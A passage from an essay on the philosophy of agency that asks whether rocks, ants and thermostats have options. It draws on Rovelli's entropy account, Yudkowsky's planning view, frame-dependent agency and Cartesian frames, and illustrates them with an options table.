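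By this standard, {roll, float} is a bad list for an ordinary rock, since adding "float" doesn't help to explain anything the rock does. This improves on letting the tester write whatever she likes. But if we judge by behaviour, a rock with a fan that always stays off gets the same verdict, although it has the means to float. How many options an ant has depends on how complicated ants are. Behavioural ecologists increasingly use decision theory to predict what animals do, as List notes, but an ant that followed three simple rules would have no more options than the thermostat. The standard also depends on comparing an explanation by goals with a mechanical one, and the result of that comparison, as we have seen, depends heavily on what the tester assumes.

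### The physics we ignore

The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) goes further in *Agency in Physics*, arguing that to call something an agent is to ignore the physical links that lead up to its behaviour. For example, a gas heats up when something compresses it, whether that is a person pushing a piston or the wind pushing air down a mountainside. Rovelli calls both the person and the wind agents, because in describing the gas we start with the compression and don't ask what caused it.

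In this broad sense, a rock can be an agent. In one of Rovelli's examples, a meteorite that hits the Moon is an "external agent" to anyone who studies the Moon's surface and ignores where the meteorite came from. He has narrower terms for systems whose internal workings govern what they do. An "internal agent" has workings that we could reconstruct, like a computer that controls a door. A thermostat seems to belong here too. An "independent agent", such as a person deciding whether to open the door, has workings too complex for us to reconstruct. So if biologists learned enough about ants, an ant could go from an independent agent to an internal one without changing.

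Rovelli also connects choices with entropy. A choice among N alternatives produces log₂ N bits of information, because afterwards we can see which of the N happened. He argues that this information must come from somewhere, and that the only possible source is an increase in entropy:

log₂ N < ΔS,

where ΔS is the increase, measured here in bits. His model is a hot body that occasionally touches one of N cooler bodies at random and warms it slightly. Before the contact, the N bodies are equally warm. Afterwards one of them is warmer, so there were N possible futures. When heat Q flows from a body at temperature T₁ to a cooler one at T₂, entropy rises by Q/T₂ − Q/T₁. If the temperatures are equal, it doesn't rise, and no choice is possible.

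At room temperature, producing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An ant that chooses among three routes produces log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and releases far more heat than that requires with every step. But a 100-gram rock that sinks 1 cm through syrup also releases about 0.01 joules, enough for about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. This is only the most bits that the heat would allow, so it doesn't mean that the rock has any alternatives. The bound confirms that choosing takes usable energy, but it can't separate a rolling rock from an ant.

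The rock on the peak fits Rovelli's account rather well. He describes independent agency as unpredictable and irreversible, with visible later effects and new information, and the rock has all these features when it topples. We could object that a gust of wind, rather than anything inside the rock, determines which way it falls. However, the hot body in his own model has no complicated internal workings either.

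His account also has an odd consequence for systems we understand. Rovelli holds that a chess computer produces no entropy in choosing its moves, because its rules determine them. The same should be true of an ant that always takes the best route for a reason we know. Explaining why the ant took the twig would then mean that it hadn't made a choice in the sense that produces entropy. List says nearly the opposite about Luther.

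Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, consider Rovelli's account too weak. They require an agent to organise information from its surroundings into some kind of model and use that model in later interactions. Their scale runs from simple reflexes to systems that simulate possible futures. A thermostat that sorts temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough" seems to be near the bottom. Ants count as agents on their account, and in some contexts anthills do too. Rocks presumably don't qualify, though the requirement is modest, since Barzegar and colleagues allow that even four electrons could have enough structure to model their surroundings.

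### Options that a system considers

A system that simulates possible futures contains some record of the alternatives, even if physics allows only one of them to happen. Later in the exchange with Gietelink Oldenziel, Vaniver suggested that options exist in that record.

Vaniver felt able to either get a drink or keep typing, and wondered where that feeling came from. A person deciding what to do considers several actions before doing one. The actions not taken are real in the sense that the person considered them, even if there was never any chance of doing them. A thermostat only detects which of two states it is in and switches the boiler accordingly. Vaniver concluded that we are right to say a thermostat has no actions, even though it reacts to more than a rock does.

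Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already given a more detailed account along these lines. He describes a simple planning program that starts with the present state and a list of basic actions. It works out which states those actions would lead to, then which states it could get to from there, and so on, labelling each one "reachable". If the goal gets the label, the program has a plan. Similarly, someone who knows the roads from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley knows, without making the trip, that she can reach Berkeley. Yudkowsky proposes that the feeling that we could do something is what this label feels like from the inside.

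Even a completely deterministic program has to label several actions as possible, although it will perform only one, because it can't pick the best action without working out what the others would lead to. Yudkowsky concludes that someone can truthfully say "I could jump off that cliff" even if physics guarantees that she won't. She means that jumping is one of the actions she can consider when planning, and that she would fall if she chose it.

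This gives us a way to find the action set. Suppose one robot ant calculates its chances of reaching the sugar by the twig, the stone and the sand, gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and takes the twig. Another robot ant contains only the instruction "take the twig". Faced with these three routes, they always do the same thing, and physics allows each of them only one future. But an engineer could read their programs and discover that the first considers three options and the second considers none. Similarly, the rock with the fan would have the option of floating if something inside it compared floating with rolling. The tester can now find the list of options instead of making it up, but she has to look inside the system to do so.

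But what a system considers can differ from what it is able to do. An engineer could add "fly" to the first robot's list without giving it wings. And a driver who brakes out of habit may never have considered swerving, though we might still say she could have swerved. List points out that decision theorists recognise this difference, since they use terms such as "consideration set" for the options a person has in mind, as opposed to all the options she has. He also argues that if options existed only in the imagination, people would be wrong every time they thought they had a choice. Yudkowsky could reply that they aren't wrong, because a thought such as "I could take the stairs" is about what would follow from choosing the stairs.

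It is also hard to say what belongs even on a person's list of options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) holds that an option shouldn't include anything the agent is unsure of, but that the options should be detailed enough to distinguish every available act. "Walk across the frozen lake" breaks the first rule for someone who isn't sure the ice will hold. "Try to walk across" may break the second, because there are several ways to try. Schwarz thinks these rules often conflict, and proposes "virtual" options that serve only as things to deliberate about.

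On this account, whether an ant has options depends on whether anything inside it compares alternatives before it moves, and Vaniver admitted not knowing enough about ants to say. Desert ants can store the way to more than one feeder, and when one feeder was missing, most of the ants that knew another turned towards it. But an ant could do this by following one vector, failing to find the feeder, and only then recalling the next vector. It would never have compared the two feeders, so it would have set out with no more options than a thermostat, even though it remembered a second place to go. Ants can also learn to avoid pits, but learning from a fall doesn't require considering alternatives either.

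### Choosing a frame

Perhaps the ant has no single true list of options, and its options depend on the observer's choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this kind of view to agency as a whole, arguing that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments we have to make first. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on the frame.

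We have to draw a boundary before we can say which system we mean. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Likewise, we could draw the boundary around a thermostat alone or include the boiler.

We need a causal model to decide whether a system is the source of its own actions. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. But as we saw with the thermometer and its blueprint, choosing different variables can change which part of a model counts as making the decision.

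Goals depend on the frame because we can describe any system with outputs as though it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C may have the goal of doing so. A rock may have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need another principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

Suppose a system follows a fixed rule, such as "heat when it's cold". We could say that it adapts, because its output changes with the temperature, or that it doesn't, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

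This is a philosophical argument, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof for later. Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame, it isn't a property of the system. That doesn't necessarily follow. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to her train and 30 metres per second relative to the ground, and both are facts about her motion. The comparison with physics is incomplete, though, because physicists can convert one speed into the other, while nobody has a rule for converting the ant's agency in one frame into its agency in another.

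Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A frame in which an ordinary rock can float is wrong about the rock. A frame in which the rock wants to convince people that it is a rock may contain no mistake we can point to, but it is useless. It would lead us to expect the rock to react if we painted it to look like a loaf of bread, and the rock wouldn't. The choice between studying an ant and studying its colony is different, because both frames are accurate and useful for different purposes.

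Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. Prediction alone can't be enough, because the rock in syrup has a supposed goal that predicts its motion perfectly. We would also want the goal to explain something that the slope and the syrup don't.

### A table with one row

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a precise way to write down one part of such a frame, the division of the world into an agent and its environment. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of states of the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination. We can write it as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. The table below shows a rock's frame above an ant's. The barrier is across the slope for the rock and across the twig for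 the ant.

| Option | No barrier | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Rock: roll | Reaches the bottom | Stops at the barrier |
| Ant: take the twig | Reaches the sugar | Stops at the barrier |
| Ant: go round the stone | Reaches the sugar | Reaches the sugar |
| Ant: stay put | Gets no sugar | Gets no sugar |

The rock's frame has only one row. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) restates a definition of Garrabrant's, on which an agent controls whether something happens if it can both ensure it and prevent it. The ant can ensure that it gets sugar by going round the stone, and it can prevent this by staying put. The rock can neither ensure nor prevent its arrival at the bottom, because that depends on the barrier. Without the barrier column, rolling ensures that the rock arrives, but the rock still can't prevent it. A system with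 one row can't control anything, because that row would have to contain the outcome in every column to ensure it and in no column to prevent it.

If we add "float" to the rock's options but it rolls anyway, the new row is identical to the old one. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as the same act, so the rock still has one option. The ant can lose options in the same way. If we delete the barrier column and record only whether it gets sugar, the twig and the stone become a single option. Leaving out detail about the outcomes can therefore reduce the ant's distinct options, even though leaving out detail about its present state allows more futures, as in List's model.

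However, we still have to decide what the rows are. Garrabrant and colleagues' most basic assumption is that an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the approach as adding a first-person perspective, with choices, to a third-person set of possible worlds.

Mathematically, we can also swap the rows and columns of the rock's table. The environment is then the agent, and it has complete control over whether the rock reaches the bottom. We would reject this frame if the barrier had fallen there by chance, and accept it if someone had put the barrier there to stop the rock, although the table is the same in both cases. If physics is deterministic and we filled in the ant's table from the exact state of every molecule, the ant would have only one row, like the rock.
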